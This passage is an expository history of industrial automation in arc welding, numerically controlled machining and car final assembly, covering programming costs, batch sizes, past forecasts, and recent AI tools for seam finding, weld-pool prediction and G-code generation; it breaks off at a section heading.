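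A laser sensor sits beside the torch, so it may not fit into a tight corner, and shiny metal scatters its light. Park, Voeurn and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Seam Segmentation for Automated Welding Robot in Construction Through Transfer Learning*, add that laser scanners make a mobile robot more expensive and harder to calibrate. They also say that early vision systems performed acceptably in laboratories but much worse on real construction work, with its changing light, reflections, vibration and obstructions.

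Collaborative robots, which came into factories from the late 2000s, made programming easier. They are light arms with limited force, so people can work close to them, although anyone nearby still needs protection from the arc and the fumes. A welder who doesn't know programming can set up a job by moving the torch by hand to the start and end of a joint and pressing a button to store each position. Without extra sensors, however, the arm repeats its stored path without detecting whether the joint is out of place, as robots did in 1980.

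Newer systems try to work out the path from a scan of the part. Cao and colleagues describe one in which a person guides a depth camera over the part and software calculates the torch's path. In another, the operator traces the joint while viewing a virtual weld in an augmented-reality display, and software turns the movement into robot code. A third finds joints with a neural network and a laser scanner, and a person corrects the ones it misses. Scanning can greatly reduce the work of programming each new part, but because it happens before welding, it doesn't help with the weld pool or with metal that moves after the scan.

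### Batch size

Programming time matters because a firm spends it once per product, however many copies it makes. In a hypothetical job where programming takes 240 minutes and the robot then saves 6 minutes per part compared with manual welding, the robot breaks even at 240 ÷ 6 = 40 parts.

| Parts in the batch | Programming time per part | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 minutes | −234 minutes |
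| 10 | 24 minutes | −180 minutes |
| 40 | 6 minutes | 0 |
| 100 | 2.4 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 14 seconds | 96 hours |

At a car plant that makes 200,000 identical bodies, the same 240 minutes would be less than a tenth of a second per body.

Some remedies for arc welding raise the break-even point in this example, and others lower it. A fixture that takes 480 minutes to build raises it from 40 parts to 120. A touch search of 30 seconds cuts the saving on each part to 5.5 minutes, which raises the break-even point to 44 parts. If a collaborative robot reduces programming to 30 minutes, the break-even point falls to 5 parts, and if a scan reduces programming to 5 minutes, the robot saves time from the first part. The example counts only time, not the price of the equipment, so real break-even points would be higher.

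Programming a robot the older way, by leading it through its path by hand, also kept it from welding in the meantime. Participants in the 1979 workshop called this time-consuming and undesirable for firms that changed products often. They wanted to write programs on a separate computer while the robot kept working, but a path calculated from drawings is reliable only if the real part matches the drawings.

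Job shops, which make small batches of different parts to order, were in the worst position. On the figures above, a shop with an order for 10 brackets would lose three hours by using a robot. It could reuse the program if the customer ordered the same brackets again, but only if it had kept the fixture and could return it to exactly the same position. Hunt and Hunt expected the financial risk to deter small firms, but at such batch sizes many of them might have had little use for a robot even if it were free.

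### Shipyards, pipelines and building sites

A shipyard makes enormous numbers of welds, many of them similar, but the parts are too large and heavy to position precisely. *Visual Servoing from Lines* describes a European project of 1998 to 2001 to improve automatic welding at the Odense Steel Shipyard in Denmark. The usual method was to calculate the robot's path from a computer model of the part and then play it back, which required a perfect model and a part in exactly the expected place.

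The researchers used a camera to guide the torch. Three-quarters of the parts to be welded consisted of three flat surfaces meeting at right angles, as in the corner of a box, so the researchers concentrated on recognizing the three lines where the surfaces meet. Recognizing this standard shape in varying positions was much easier than recognizing any possible joint.

Automation within a shipyard has been uneven for the same reasons. Naval Today's *HII, HD Hyundai bring intelligent welding to Ingalls shipyard* (2026) describes a large naval yard in Mississippi that already has automated lines for flat panels and uses robots to make bulkheads. Workers there still weld larger units of the ship mostly by hand.

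Batch size is less of an obstacle on a long pipeline, where crews weld the same kind of circular joint thousands of times. For decades, contractors have used welding heads that travel around the pipe on a metal band while an operator watches and adjusts them. These machines are most economical on long runs of large pipe. Manual welding has lasted much longer on short lines, repairs and awkward connections between sections, because these jobs involve few repetitions and the crew has to carry and set up the equipment for each joint.

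Building sites combine most of these difficulties. The steel stays in place, so the robot has to go to each joint, often at a height and in poor light, to make a few welds. The time spent moving and setting up the robot has the same effect as programming time in the batch example, but the crew has to repeat this work at every location.

Some engineers are working separately on getting robots to the joint. *4 Legged Robot That Can Climb Ship Hulls For Welding & Painting* (Dubey, 2026) reports that Kawasaki Heavy Industries has unveiled a four-legged robot that climbs ships' hulls to weld. A robot that can reach a joint must still find it, follow it and control the weld pool.

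### Early forecasts for arc-welding robots

People in the industry knew about most of these problems in the 1970s and expected to solve them fairly soon. Hunter (1978), in *Automation of arc welding*, thought that automation was accelerating because people were becoming less willing to accept welding as a manual job. The 1977 and 1979 workshops both ran Delphi surveys on when robots would get the senses they needed. These were the average answers:

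| | On sale (1977 survey) | On half of new robots (1977 survey) | On sale (1979 survey) | Share of new robots in 1985 (1979 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vision (edges, holes, corners) | 1978 | 1990 | 1981 | 18% |
| Complex vision (recognizing shapes) | 1983 | 1993 | 1984 | 10% |

In just over two years, the expected date for simple vision moved back by three years. Part of the change may come from the wording, since the 1979 survey asked when vision would be available at a price users could justify, which averaged $10,800. Still, the 1977 participants had expected simple vision to be on sale the following year, and the 1979 welding group knew of only one research institute working on sensors for welding robots, the Stanford Research Institute.

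The forecasts of first sales were not far off. Hunt and Hunt wrote in 1983 that seam-following arc-welding robots were available, but experts disagreed about how quickly their use would grow. The disagreement was justified, because a robot that could follow a seam might still fail to adjust to the gap between the parts, or cost too much to program for a small batch.

The 1977 participants were much too optimistic about programming. On average, they expected computers to write robot programs automatically by 1986 and half of new robots to use this method by 1996. But at least a quarter answered that the method would never reach half of new robots. One participant objected that even programming away from the robot would not be cost-effective for half of all robots in the foreseeable future. In 2026, researchers were still testing ways for a robot to plan its own path to an ordinary weld.

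Hunt and Hunt made the most specific forecast, predicting that the United States would have 8,700 to 14,100 welding robots by 1990. That would be 24 to 38 percent of the roughly 37,000 robots of all kinds that the country actually had in 1991. Welding was one of the main uses of robots at the time, so the forecast could well be about right, even though their forecast for all robots was too high. They also expected 63 to 71 percent of welding robots to work outside the car industry, in plants that do more arc welding and often make smaller batches. That was probably less accurate, because carmakers and their suppliers were still the main buyers of robots in the early 2000s.

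One forecast was that robots would displace 15 to 20 percent of welders' jobs in car plants by 1990. This seems low beside body shops with 94 percent automation, but the two figures measure different things. Older automatic machines had already taken over some of the work, and a car company's welders also include people who repair bad welds or join parts outside the body shop.

### AI-guided welding in 2025 and 2026

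Recent research applies neural networks to both finding the joint and controlling the weld pool. Park and colleagues developed software to find joints in construction steel, where glare can hide a seam or create a false one. It labels each pixel of a camera image as joint, plate or background, then draws a path along the middle of the joint. They retrained an existing network with more emphasis on keeping the seam continuous than on labeling individual pixels correctly, because a few missing pixels can break the path in two.

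The retrained network's labels overlapped with the true seam by 82 percent, up from 59 percent before retraining. It found at least part of the seam in about 96 percent of the 121 test images where the original network had missed it completely. Park and colleagues then had a robot follow the planned path while a laser scanner measured its distance from the real joint. The average error was 2.47 mm, compared with 24.12 mm for an earlier system.

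Participants in the 1979 survey called a part's position "crude" if users knew it to within an inch (25 mm), and "precise" if they knew it to within 0.05 inches (1.3 mm). The earlier system's average error was about as large as the crude limit, while the new system's is about twice the precise limit. Welding wire is often only about 1 mm thick, so an error of 2.5 mm can still put the weld beside the joint. The robot therefore used the laser measurements to correct its path before welding.

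Park and colleagues ran this test indoors under ordinary lighting and left out images in which glare hid the seam entirely. Four other networks they tried could not find the joint well enough to plan a path. Their results concern the position of the torch before welding, so a contractor would still want to know how many finished welds pass inspection.

Cao and colleagues studied control of the weld pool with a human operator in charge. The operator wore a virtual-reality headset showing live video of a TIG weld on stainless steel 1.85 mm thick, and changed the robot's speed by raising or lowering a hand controller. A neural network used recent images and the current speed to predict how the pool would look five seconds later. The operator could compare this prediction with a picture of the desired pool and correct the speed before the error fully developed.

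The researchers deliberately shifted the robot's speed by 1 mm per second and timed how long the pool took to return to its proper width. Three trained operators each took the test with and without the prediction:

| Operator | Recovery time without prediction | Recovery time with prediction | Unevenness of the weld's underside without prediction | Unevenness with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
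| A | 2.75 s | 1.47 s | 0.49 mm | 0.38 mm |
| B | 2.98 s | 1.62 s | 0.53 mm | 0.41 mm |
| C | 2.88 s | 1.55 s | 0.55 mm | 0.33 mm |

On average, the prediction cut the recovery time by 46 percent and the unevenness by 29 percent. The underside matters because it shows how evenly the weld has penetrated. The study had only three operators, and their tasks were not always identical. Cao and colleagues describe two of operator A's trials in detail, and the robot slowed down in the trial without prediction but sped up in the trial with it. The disturbance was also simpler than those on a real job, where the gap, the metal and the angle can all change together. Cao and colleagues hope eventually to train a robot on the operators' responses so it can make the corrections itself.

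Companies are putting AI-guided machines into yards and factories, but they have published much less about the results. In August 2026 Ingalls began a pilot with the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries in areas that still depend on manual welding. Naval Today reports that the machines recognize the workpiece, correct the torch's position as they weld and record data for quality control. The yard will use the pilot to look for efficiency gains.

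Xinhua's *At your service* (2026) reports that more than ten factories that make ships, bridges and steel structures are using a Chinese start-up's AI welding robot. If so, the technology has moved beyond demonstrations, but the number of factories is weak evidence of how much of their welding the robot does. A buyer would also need to know how many welds fail inspection and how often a person has to step in.

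Getting such a system to work on site can take a long time. Global Times' *China's first self-developed marine welding robot system enters service* (2026) describes a robot that welds heavy, custom-made parts of offshore oil and gas platforms. Its developer, Offshore Oil Engineering, finished assembling the system in August 2025, then spent nearly ten months debugging and testing it on site before it entered service. The company reports that the system met all its design requirements, but a firm that budgeted only for the robot would have missed the cost of those months of integration work.

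### The claimed shortage of welders

People who sell or develop welding robots often argue that there are too few welders. MarineLink's *Rebuilding U.S. Shipbuilding One Weld at a Time* (2026), an interview with the chief revenue officer of the welding-robot maker Path Robotics, mentions a "dearth of welding talent" across manufacturing in its introduction but gives no figures. Park and colleagues also mention a shortage of skilled welders, in passing, as a reason for their research.

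Trade bodies publish figures, but these often show how many new welders employers will need over several years, which is different from a shortage. If 10 percent of the workers in a trade of 100,000 retire or change occupation every year, employers will need 50,000 new workers over five years even if the trade doesn't grow. If 50,000 people train for it in that time, there will be no shortage. Trade bodies also have a reason to publish large numbers, since their members benefit from having more applicants and some of the bodies sell training and certificates.

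Better evidence of a shortage would be welders' pay rising faster than pay in similar trades, together with vacancies that stay open for a long time at the going wage. An employer who can't find welders may be offering too little. Local shortages are quite plausible, for example of welders qualified for naval work near a yard that has just won a large contract, but they don't show a national shortage.

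Even a real shortage of welders might do less for automation than robot makers suggest. In the batch example, suppose welders and programmers earn the same, and a shortage then raises welders' pay by 20 percent. Each minute of welding the robot saves becomes worth 20 percent more, so the break-even point falls from 40 parts to 34. Cutting programming time from 240 minutes to 30 would lower it to 5.

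## Machining and numerical control

Machine tools that followed coded instructions went on sale in 1955, six years before General Motors installed its first industrial robot. Enthusiasts expected them to take over metal cutting almost everywhere. American firms bought few for about 20 years, then many more as computers became cheap.

### From a drawing to a tool path

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting edge to make round parts such as shafts. A milling machine instead spins the cutter and moves it across a clamped workpiece to make flat faces, slots and curved surfaces. The machinist guides a manual machine by turning handwheels and reading the tool's position from dials.

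Numerical control (NC) replaces the handwheels with motors that follow a list of positions and speeds. Most machines use a programming language called G-code. These four lines would mill a slot 60 mm long, 10 mm wide and 2 mm deep with a cutter 10 mm across:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| G0 X10 Y20 Z5 | Move quickly to a point 5 mm above the metal |
| G1 Z-2 F100 | Cut down to 2 mm below the surface, at 100 mm per minute |
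| G1 X60 F300 | Cut sideways from X10 to X60, at 300 mm per minute |
| G0 Z5 | Lift the cutter clear |

The third line moves the cutter 50 mm, which takes ten seconds. A complete program would also select the cutter and start it spinning.

A drawing shows the edges of the slot, but the program describes the path of the cutter's center, so the programmer has to allow for the cutter's radius. One edge of this slot should be at Y25, 5 mm from the cutter's path. If the cutter has worn down to 9.8 mm across, that edge will be 0.1 mm out of place. The programmer also assumes the workpiece will be in a known position. If someone clamps it half a millimeter to one side, the whole slot will be half a millimeter off, and nothing in these four lines will detect the mistake.

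In *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, Robert Ayres (1989) estimated how many numbers it takes to specify different cuts. A drilled hole takes about five, for its position, depth, radius and finish. A general milling cut can take 13, and for a curved surface such as a turbine blade, some of them change throughout the cut. Such surfaces are very hard to cut accurately by hand, so aircraft makers had more to gain from coded instructions than most firms did.

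### The first 25 years

The US Air Force sponsored the first experiments with numerical control between 1948 and 1953. The aim was to make aircraft parts more precisely, according to Hunt and Hunt. By the early 1960s, some observers thought the new machines seriously threatened job growth for machine-tool operators. But the machine-tool builders' trade association told a national commission on automation that metalworking industries would employ 15 percent more people by 1975, as the United Nations agency UNIDO reports.

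Hunt and Hunt's table of American machines shows how slowly numerical control actually spread:

| Year | NC machines shipped | Total NC machines | Growth in total that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2,100 | 8,100 | not given |
| 1967 | 3,000 | 14,000 | 27% |
| 1971 | 1,200 | 22,400 | 6% |
| 1975 | 4,000 | 34,900 | 13% |
| 1981 | 7,900 | 73,000 | 12% |

Annual shipments fell 60 percent between 1967 and 1971. A forecaster who extended the 1967 growth rate to 1981 would have expected about 410,000 machines, more than five times the number in the table.

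The 1981 total is probably too low, because it seems to leave out imports. An inventory two years later found about 103,000 machines, a bigger increase than American makers could account for, since they had been shipping fewer than 9,000 a year. But even 103,000 was a small share of the country's machine tools, not far above Hunt and Hunt's estimate of 3 to 4 percent.

Hunt and Hunt's first reason for the slow spread of numerical control was its narrow range of uses, and an example from Ayres shows why mass producers could do without it. A V-8 engine block needed 600 machining operations in 1975. Skilled machinists in a job shop would have spent 600 minutes on them, at a cost of at least $2,500. A car-engine plant needed one minute of labor and about $25, because its purpose-built machines drilled many holes at once. The plant made the same block for years, so it had little use for a machine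 that could easily switch to another part.

Manufacturers also saved labor in other ways. When a Swedish firm first made a type of compressor rotor in the 1950s, each one took machinists up to 200 hours. By 1979 it took 26 minutes, and none of that improvement came from numerical control.

Hunt and Hunt also blamed a lack of knowledge, because firms needed a new skill, programming. UNIDO's description of the programmer's job includes understanding how cutting speed, force, depth of cut, tool life and vibration affect one another. A firm therefore needed someone who understood both machining and programming.

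Their third reason was price. In the early 1980s the hardware alone cost $150,000 to $200,000, more than many small shops could afford. But their evidence on small firms points at least as much to lack of knowledge. A 1978 survey looked at machine-tool firms with 50 to 100 employees that were likely candidates for numerical control but did not use it. More than 72 percent had never evaluated it. Those firms may have assumed it was too expensive, but they had not worked out whether it would pay.

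### What cheap computers changed

Microprocessors made the controls much cheaper. Electronics for measurement and control had once made up about half the cost of an NC machine, but by 1981 their share was about 20 percent, according to Haustein and Maier's *The Diffusion of Flexible Automation and Robots* (1981). On a machine whose other parts cost $100,000, that drop would cut the cost of the controls from $100,000 to $25,000.

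Computer numerical control (CNC), which came into use in the early 1970s, put a computer in the machine's controls. An operator could store a program and correct it at the machine instead of waiting for someone to punch a new tape. Ayres reports that ready-made software also cut programming time to a third between 1971 and 1974. Cheap computers thus eased two of the obstacles that Hunt and Hunt described, price and programming.

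The effect was visible first in new purchases. Tchijov (1987), in *CIM Diffusion*, used the 1983 inventory of American metalworking plants to compare machines of different ages:

| Age of metal-cutting machine in 1983 | Share with numerical control |
|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 19.2% |
| 5 to 9 years | 7.3% |
| 10 to 19 years | 3.0% |
| 20 years or more | 1.0% |
| All ages | 5.5% |

A forecaster who looked only at the bottom row would have thought numerical control was still failing, although it already made up almost a fifth of recent purchases. Machine tools last for decades, so the total stock changes slowly even after buyers change what they buy.

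Price also explains why some kinds of machine changed sooner than others. An NC lathe cost about ten times as much as an ordinary lathe in the early 1970s, eight times in the early 1980s, and four times in 1985. By then, roughly a third of the lathes that American makers produced had numerical control, though some of the rise in that share may be due to a change in the source of the figures. An ordinary drilling machine cost only about $4,000, so an NC version was rarely worth buying. NC models made up 1.5 percent of drilling machines in the early 1980s, a smaller share than in the mid-1960s, partly because firms were buying more versatile machines that could both drill and mill.

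Ayres argued that numerical control's share of all machine tools was a misleading measure, because many of the older and smaller machines did no production work and many others were specialized automatic machines that did not need reprogramming. Numerical control accounted for about 5 percent of machine tools in 1983, but Ayres guessed that it had already reached at least 25 percent of its potential market.

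CNC later became ordinary equipment in machine shops. In a trade survey published as *Executive Summary*, shops had a median of nine CNC machines in production in 2014, and about a fifth had no more than two or three. This suggests that price no longer kept small shops from buying CNC machines, though it doesn't show CNC's share of all machine tools.

### What software took over from the machinist

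The General Accounting Office, an agency that investigates for Congress, compared who did each step of a machining job in 1976. Ayres reproduced its table:

| Step | Manual machine | NC machine | Machining center | Flexible manufacturing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move workpiece to machine | Person | Person | Person | Computer |
| Load and clamp workpiece | Person | Person | Person | Computer |
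| Select and insert tool | Person | Person | Computer | Computer |
| Set speeds | Person | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Control cutting | Person | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Put tools and motions in sequence | Person | Person | Computer | Computer |
| Unload part | Person | Person | Person | Computer |

A machining center is an NC milling machine that changes its own cutters. A flexible manufacturing system links several machines with automatic transport.

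The transfer of work was less complete than the table suggests. Someone still had to choose the speeds and the path before the computer could apply them, and this job often moved from the machinist to a programmer in an office. Later computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software calculates the path from a digital model of the part, but the programmer still chooses the operations, their order and the cutters.

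Clamping also involves more than the table shows. The clamps must hold the workpiece still against the force of the cutter without bending it or blocking the cutter's path. If the part needs cutting on several sides, someone has to turn it, reclamp it and find the reference position again so that the new cuts line up with the earlier ones.

During the cut, a machinist watches the color and length of the metal chips, listens to the cutter and may smell hot oil. These are signs of wear, vibration or overheating. A basic NC machine follows its program whether the tool is sharp or nearly broken.

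New programs also need testing on real metal. Ayres cites typical figures for a newly designed part, which still had a 20 percent probability of an out-of-tolerance defect in parts 6 to 15 and 10 percent in parts 16 to 25. Mistakes in programming or setup were the main cause, and a skilled machinist usually had to find and correct them. A shop with an order for ten parts would finish the job before the probability of a defect fell to 10 percent. This helps explain why shops still employ so many machinists.

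### David Noble's argument

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers favored numerical control partly to take control of production away from machinists. In the late 1940s, General Electric and other firms developed an alternative called record-playback, which kept the machinist as the programmer. The machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them to make more.

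With numerical control, someone other than the machinist could write the program from a drawing. Managers hoped to set the method and pace of work from the office and to employ less skilled operators at the machine. Noble thought this appealed strongly to firms that faced powerful unions after the Second World War. He also thought Air Force money mattered, because it let engineers develop complicated, expensive systems without making them affordable for ordinary shops. In his view, record-playback lost for reasons that had little to do with its technical merits.

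An economic reply is that record-playback could copy only what a machinist could do by hand, while the Air Force wanted complex curved parts that most machinists could not make. Engineers could also correct one dimension in a coded program without having someone make the whole part again.

Numerical control also let firms use expensive machines more fully. In small-batch production, a machine tool spent about 6 percent of the year cutting metal, and much of the rest went on idle shifts, setup and loading. Ayres cites a German study in which one NC milling machine replaced two or three ordinary ones because it spent less time waiting between cuts, though it cut no faster. A firm could want that saving whether or not it wanted more control over its workers.

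The slow spread of numerical control is also hard to reconcile with Noble's account. If managers had wanted control above almost everything else, more of those small firms would at least have evaluated it. And industry did accept playback elsewhere, since users taught most early robots by leading the arm through the job.

But these replies explain which machines firms bought better than which machines engineers developed. Noble's claim is partly about development, and sales figures from the 1970s can't show how good record-playback would have become with the same military funding. Both motives could have been at work. Even if Noble was right about what managers wanted, they got only part of it, because they still needed machinists to get new programs working.

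### Forecasts of the automatic factory

In 1975 Eugene Merchant of the machine-tool maker Cincinnati Milacron reported on a Delphi survey by an international body of production engineers. Baudin (2020), in *A 1975 Technology Forecast*, quotes the main results. The experts' median dates were:

- 1980 for software, in wide use, that would automate and optimize every step in making a part
- 1985 for complete factories that a central computer would run and optimize
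- 1990 for more than half of new machine tools to be part of computer-controlled systems that moved parts automatically

The third forecast describes flexible manufacturing systems, which engineers first built in the 1960s. Workpieces travel on pallets between several NC machines, while a central computer routes each pallet to its next machine and sends that machine the right program. The appeal was that parts would spend less time waiting. Merchant had found that a part spent only 5 percent of its time in the factory on a machine, and was being cut for only 30 percent of that machine time, or 1.5 percent of the total.

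The number of these systems grew quickly, but from almost nothing. Ayres reports that the United States had 4 at the beginning of 1975 and 46 ten years later, out of about 250 worldwide. One market forecast was for 280 in the United States by 1990. Even with 20 machines each, those 280 systems would have contained only 5,600 machines, compared with about 1.7 million metal-cutting machines in American metalworking plants.

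Ayres nevertheless thought the forecasts were proving accurate. Respondents to a Society of Manufacturing Engineers survey in 1977 and 1978 had predicted that 15 percent of new machine tools would go into flexible systems or similar uses by 1987, and 50 percent by 1990. He thought figures from Finland confirmed this. Of the 300 NC machines sold there each year, 60, or 20 percent, were for flexible systems.

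But the forecast was about all machine tools, and the Finnish figure covers only those with numerical control (NC). The two would agree only if about three-quarters of all machine tools sold in Finland had NC. In the United States in the mid-1980s, about 6 percent of the machine tools produced had it. If a fifth of those had gone into flexible systems, they would have made up just over 1 percent of all new machine tools. Because NC machines were expensive, they accounted for 45 percent of the value of production, so a forecast about spending would have looked much better than one about the number of machines.

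Flexible systems were also less automatic and less flexible than their name suggested. Smaller ones cost up to $5 million and large ones closer to $20 million. The smaller ones still relied on people for most setup, loading and inspection, and early systems generally could not switch to parts of very different sizes or shapes.

The Ingersoll Milling Machine Company in Illinois tried to go further with a $20 million system that would make 25,000 different parts a year, half of them only once. It had to spend two years replacing 1,300 computer programs and 225 separate files just to connect ordering, scheduling and billing. Ayres doubted that the company had fully reached its goal, even after more than a decade of development.

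Merchant was still confident in 1983, and cited the technological forecasts of the previous ten years as part of the evidence for a strong trend toward computer-run factories (Merchant, 1983, in *Flexible Manufacturing Systems*). Those forecasts were weak support, since many of them came from people who already believed in the trend, and the earliest predicted dates had begun to pass.

Merchant's later account was more sober. Merchant, Dornfeld and Wright (2005), in *Manufacturing*, describe a "long, frustrating struggle" in which, at first, only a few pioneering companies got the full benefits. They attribute the trouble to firms that engineered the technology well but neglected how their employees would communicate and cooperate. Their explanation may be right, but it leaves out the technical work that nobody had yet automated, such as correcting a new program when the first part came out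 wrong.

### Machines that run unattended

Some factories left machine tools running without people in the 1980s. A well-known example was Fanuc's plant in Fuji, Japan. According to Ayres, unattended machining at the time required workers to supervise many test runs of each program, prepare the fixtures and tools by hand, choose cautious cutting speeds, and avoid difficult shapes. It was also limited to parts that needed an accuracy no finer than 0.002 inches (0.05 mm), which is 20 times coarser than the most precise work machinists do.

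Tool wear shows why unattended machines had to be run so cautiously. Ayres notes that tools from the same batch can differ fourfold in how long they last. Suppose some last 30 minutes and others 120. A machinist can keep using each tool until it shows signs of wear. An unattended machine without sensors must either replace every tool before 30 minutes are up, wasting most of the life of the better ones, or risk ruining parts.

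The researchers Wright and Bourne, whom Ayres quotes, expected unattended machines to be able to diagnose and recover from their own errors by 2010. Ayres suspected that this was too early. Computers still could not beat the best chess players after decades of effort, so Ayres thought it implausible that they would replace skilled machinists any sooner. This caution was justified, since employers were still hiring machinists almost 30 years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess has fixed rules and no worn tools, so success at chess was little help in predicting when machining would be automated.

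Ayres was less cautious about sensors, and expected machine tools that adjusted themselves by sight or touch to be fairly widespread by 2000. Even much simpler sensing took longer to become standard. In another edition of the *Executive Summary* survey, only about a third of shops used probes on their machines to check for broken tools or measure parts. Among the shops the survey rated best, 45 percent did.

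Shops can now run proven jobs overnight with devices that feed in new metal, spare cutters that replace worn ones, and probes that stop the machine if something is wrong. People prepare all this during the day, and that work is much easier to justify for a job that repeats for many hours than for an order for a single part.

### Machining programs written by AI

Early chatbots could write G-code, but only a small part of what a machining program needs. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 produced more correct tool paths than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling.

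Researchers then added checks. In *GLLM*, Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert (2025) trained a small language model to turn plain-language instructions into G-code. Their system compares the resulting path with a safe one and tries again if the two differ too much. In *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, Lee (2026) builds on this with a formal mathematical safety check.

*MillBill* (2026) reports the most demanding test so far. It covers 100 parts from an online library of designs, 90 of which need cutting from more than one direction. Each AI system received a digital model of the part and the block of metal to cut it from, and had to produce the complete programs. The researchers simulated the cutting and measured how much of the finished surface was within 0.1 mm of the design and how much the cutter had gouged, because metal can't be put back once it has been cut away.

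| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface gouged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% |

On its own, Qwen, a fairly small model, scored below the 10.6 percent that leaving the metal uncut would have earned. In MillBill, the same model chooses only the operations, cutters and cutting settings, while conventional software calculates every movement. That software scored 97.0 percent with a standard plan and no language model, so Qwen added less than half a percentage point.

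GPT-6 Astra's result is more impressive in some ways, because it wrote its own geometry software for each part and got no feedback, on a budget of $2 per part. MillBill could simulate its programs and correct them, with up to three attempts in all. On its first attempt, MillBill scored 95.6 percent, only slightly ahead of GPT-6 Astra. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra scored 90.2 percent and MillBill 89.3 percent.

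These scores are averages over the surface, so they do not mean that 94 or 97 percent of the parts would be usable. A single hole in the wrong place can make a part scrap. The models that wrote their own code made most of their mistakes in converting positions for cuts from the side and in allowing for the size of the tool. A mistake in allowing for tool size would misplace the edge of the slot in the earlier example.

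The simulation also leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and the bending of the cutter under load. It doesn't check screw threads, and six of the parts were too long for a typical machine. The test therefore measures the programmer's job much better than the machinist's.

Automating the programming could still matter a great deal for small batches, where programming takes a large share of the time. MillBill needed an average of 16 minutes per part. If a shop now spends four hours programming a part it will make only once, a reliable system of this kind could save most of that time. Someone would still have to clamp the metal for each setup and measure the result.

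## Final assembly of cars

Most final assembly work is the kind of handling that machine shops still leave to people. GM, Volkswagen, Toyota and Tesla have all tried to automate much more of it, and all were disappointed.

### A peg and a hole

Engineers often study assembly by looking at how a round peg fits into a round hole. The clearance is the difference between the two diameters. Evans and colleagues describe tests at the Draper Laboratory in Massachusetts in which a machine put bearings 1.6 inches (41 mm) across into holes with a clearance of 0.0007 inches (0.018 mm), about a quarter of the width of a human hair. A good robot of 1980 could return to a stored position to within 0.3 mm, which is 17 times that clearance. A robot that only played back a stored path would nearly always hit the rim of the hole with the peg.

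A bevel around the rim of the hole helps. If the bevel is 1 mm wide, a peg that arrives 0.3 mm off center lands on the slope and can slide toward the middle, but only if it is free to move sideways. A stiff arm keeps pushing it along the wrong line. If it takes 100 newtons to push the gripper 1 mm out of position, an error of 0.3 mm presses the peg against the side of the hole with 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a 3 kg object. If the gripper gave way ten times as easily, the force would be 3 newtons.

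The peg may also be tilted, which matters more as the peg goes deeper. A tilted peg touches the hole near the rim on one side and at its tip on the other. The largest tilt that fits, in radians, is roughly the clearance divided by the depth. For the Draper bearings, that is about half a degree at a depth of 2 mm and a twentieth of a degree at 20 mm.

Once the peg touches on both sides, it can jam, like a wide drawer pushed at one corner. Friction at the two points cancels the push, and pushing harder in the same direction increases the friction. A person feels the drawer stick, eases off and wiggles it. A robot without a sense of force keeps pushing until it damages something or a safety device stops it.

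Draper's engineers calculated which combinations of pushing and twisting would keep a peg moving. They found that a springy wrist would do the same job as force sensors and a computer correcting the arm, but more cheaply. The wrist, called a remote center compliance, fits between the arm and the gripper. Its flexible supports let the peg move as if it were held by the tip. When the tip touches one side of the hole, the peg shifts sideways without tilting. On an ordinary springy mounting, the same contact would tilt the peg and make a jam more likely. With this wrist, the machine could insert one of the bearings in 0.2 seconds.

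By 1977 a machine could do one of the most precise jobs in assembly. The assembly group at the 1979 National Bureau of Standards workshop thought that most industrial assembly had tolerances looser than 0.005 inches (0.13 mm), and that robots already on sale were fast and accurate enough. But the wrist helps only when the part is rigid, the gripper already holds it the right way round, and it arrives close enough to land on the bevel.

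### Parts that bend

Many of the parts installed in a car during final assembly are soft or floppy, including wiring, hoses, carpets and door seals. When a gripper holds one end of a steel peg, the gripper's position determines where the other end is, but the far end of a cable could be almost anywhere, depending on the cable's weight and stiffness and on how it lay in its box.

A door seal is a long rubber strip that a worker presses onto the edge of the door opening. Stretching a 4-meter strip by 1 percent makes it 40 mm too long. If the worker compresses the strip, it bunches up at the corners and may let in water. The worker avoids both problems by feeling how tight the rubber is and adjusting while pressing it on.

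Fixtures solved the positioning problem in spot welding, but they help much less with bundles of wires. A fixture for a bundle would need a holder at every point where the wires could move, and somebody would have to put the wires into the holders, which is a large part of the job the robot was meant to take over. The manipulation bottleneck is at its most severe here. The 1979 assembly group, which included two GM employees among its nine members, noted in a single sentence of its report that limp parts such as wires and cables "have not received enough attention".

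### One failure in a thousand

Even rigid parts are a problem on a fast line, because small failure rates add up. Suppose a robot station fits 16 parts into each assembly, and each insertion succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. All 16 succeed in 0.999^16, or 98.4 percent, of assemblies. At 60 assemblies an hour, a failure stops the station about once an hour.

| Success rate per part | Assemblies with all 16 parts fitted | Stoppages per 60 assemblies |
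|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 1.0 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

A single such station would stop once an hour, but a car has far more than 16 parts. With ten such stations in a row and no room for cars to wait between them, the line would stop about 9.5 times for every 60 cars. If each stoppage took three minutes to clear, those 60 cars would take 89 minutes instead of 60, and output would fall to about 41 cars an hour.

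People fumble parts too, perhaps more often than once in a thousand, but they usually notice at once and try again without stopping the line. The robot's real disadvantage may be in recovering from a failure. The 1979 group wrote that somebody needed to develop a theory of error recovery, including how to detect a mistake while the robot could still undo it.

Defective parts also limit a robot's success rate. If one screw in a thousand has a damaged thread, a robot that uses every screw it is given can't succeed more than 99.9 percent of the time, however good its arm is. The group suggested making a special grade of parts for robots, with tighter tolerances and no defects. That would reduce stoppages but make every part more expensive.

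The workshop's inspection group also noted that people check parts as they handle them, without anyone telling them to, and can't say exactly how. Factories therefore had no written description of these checks that an engineer could turn into a program.

### Forecasts of touch and assembly

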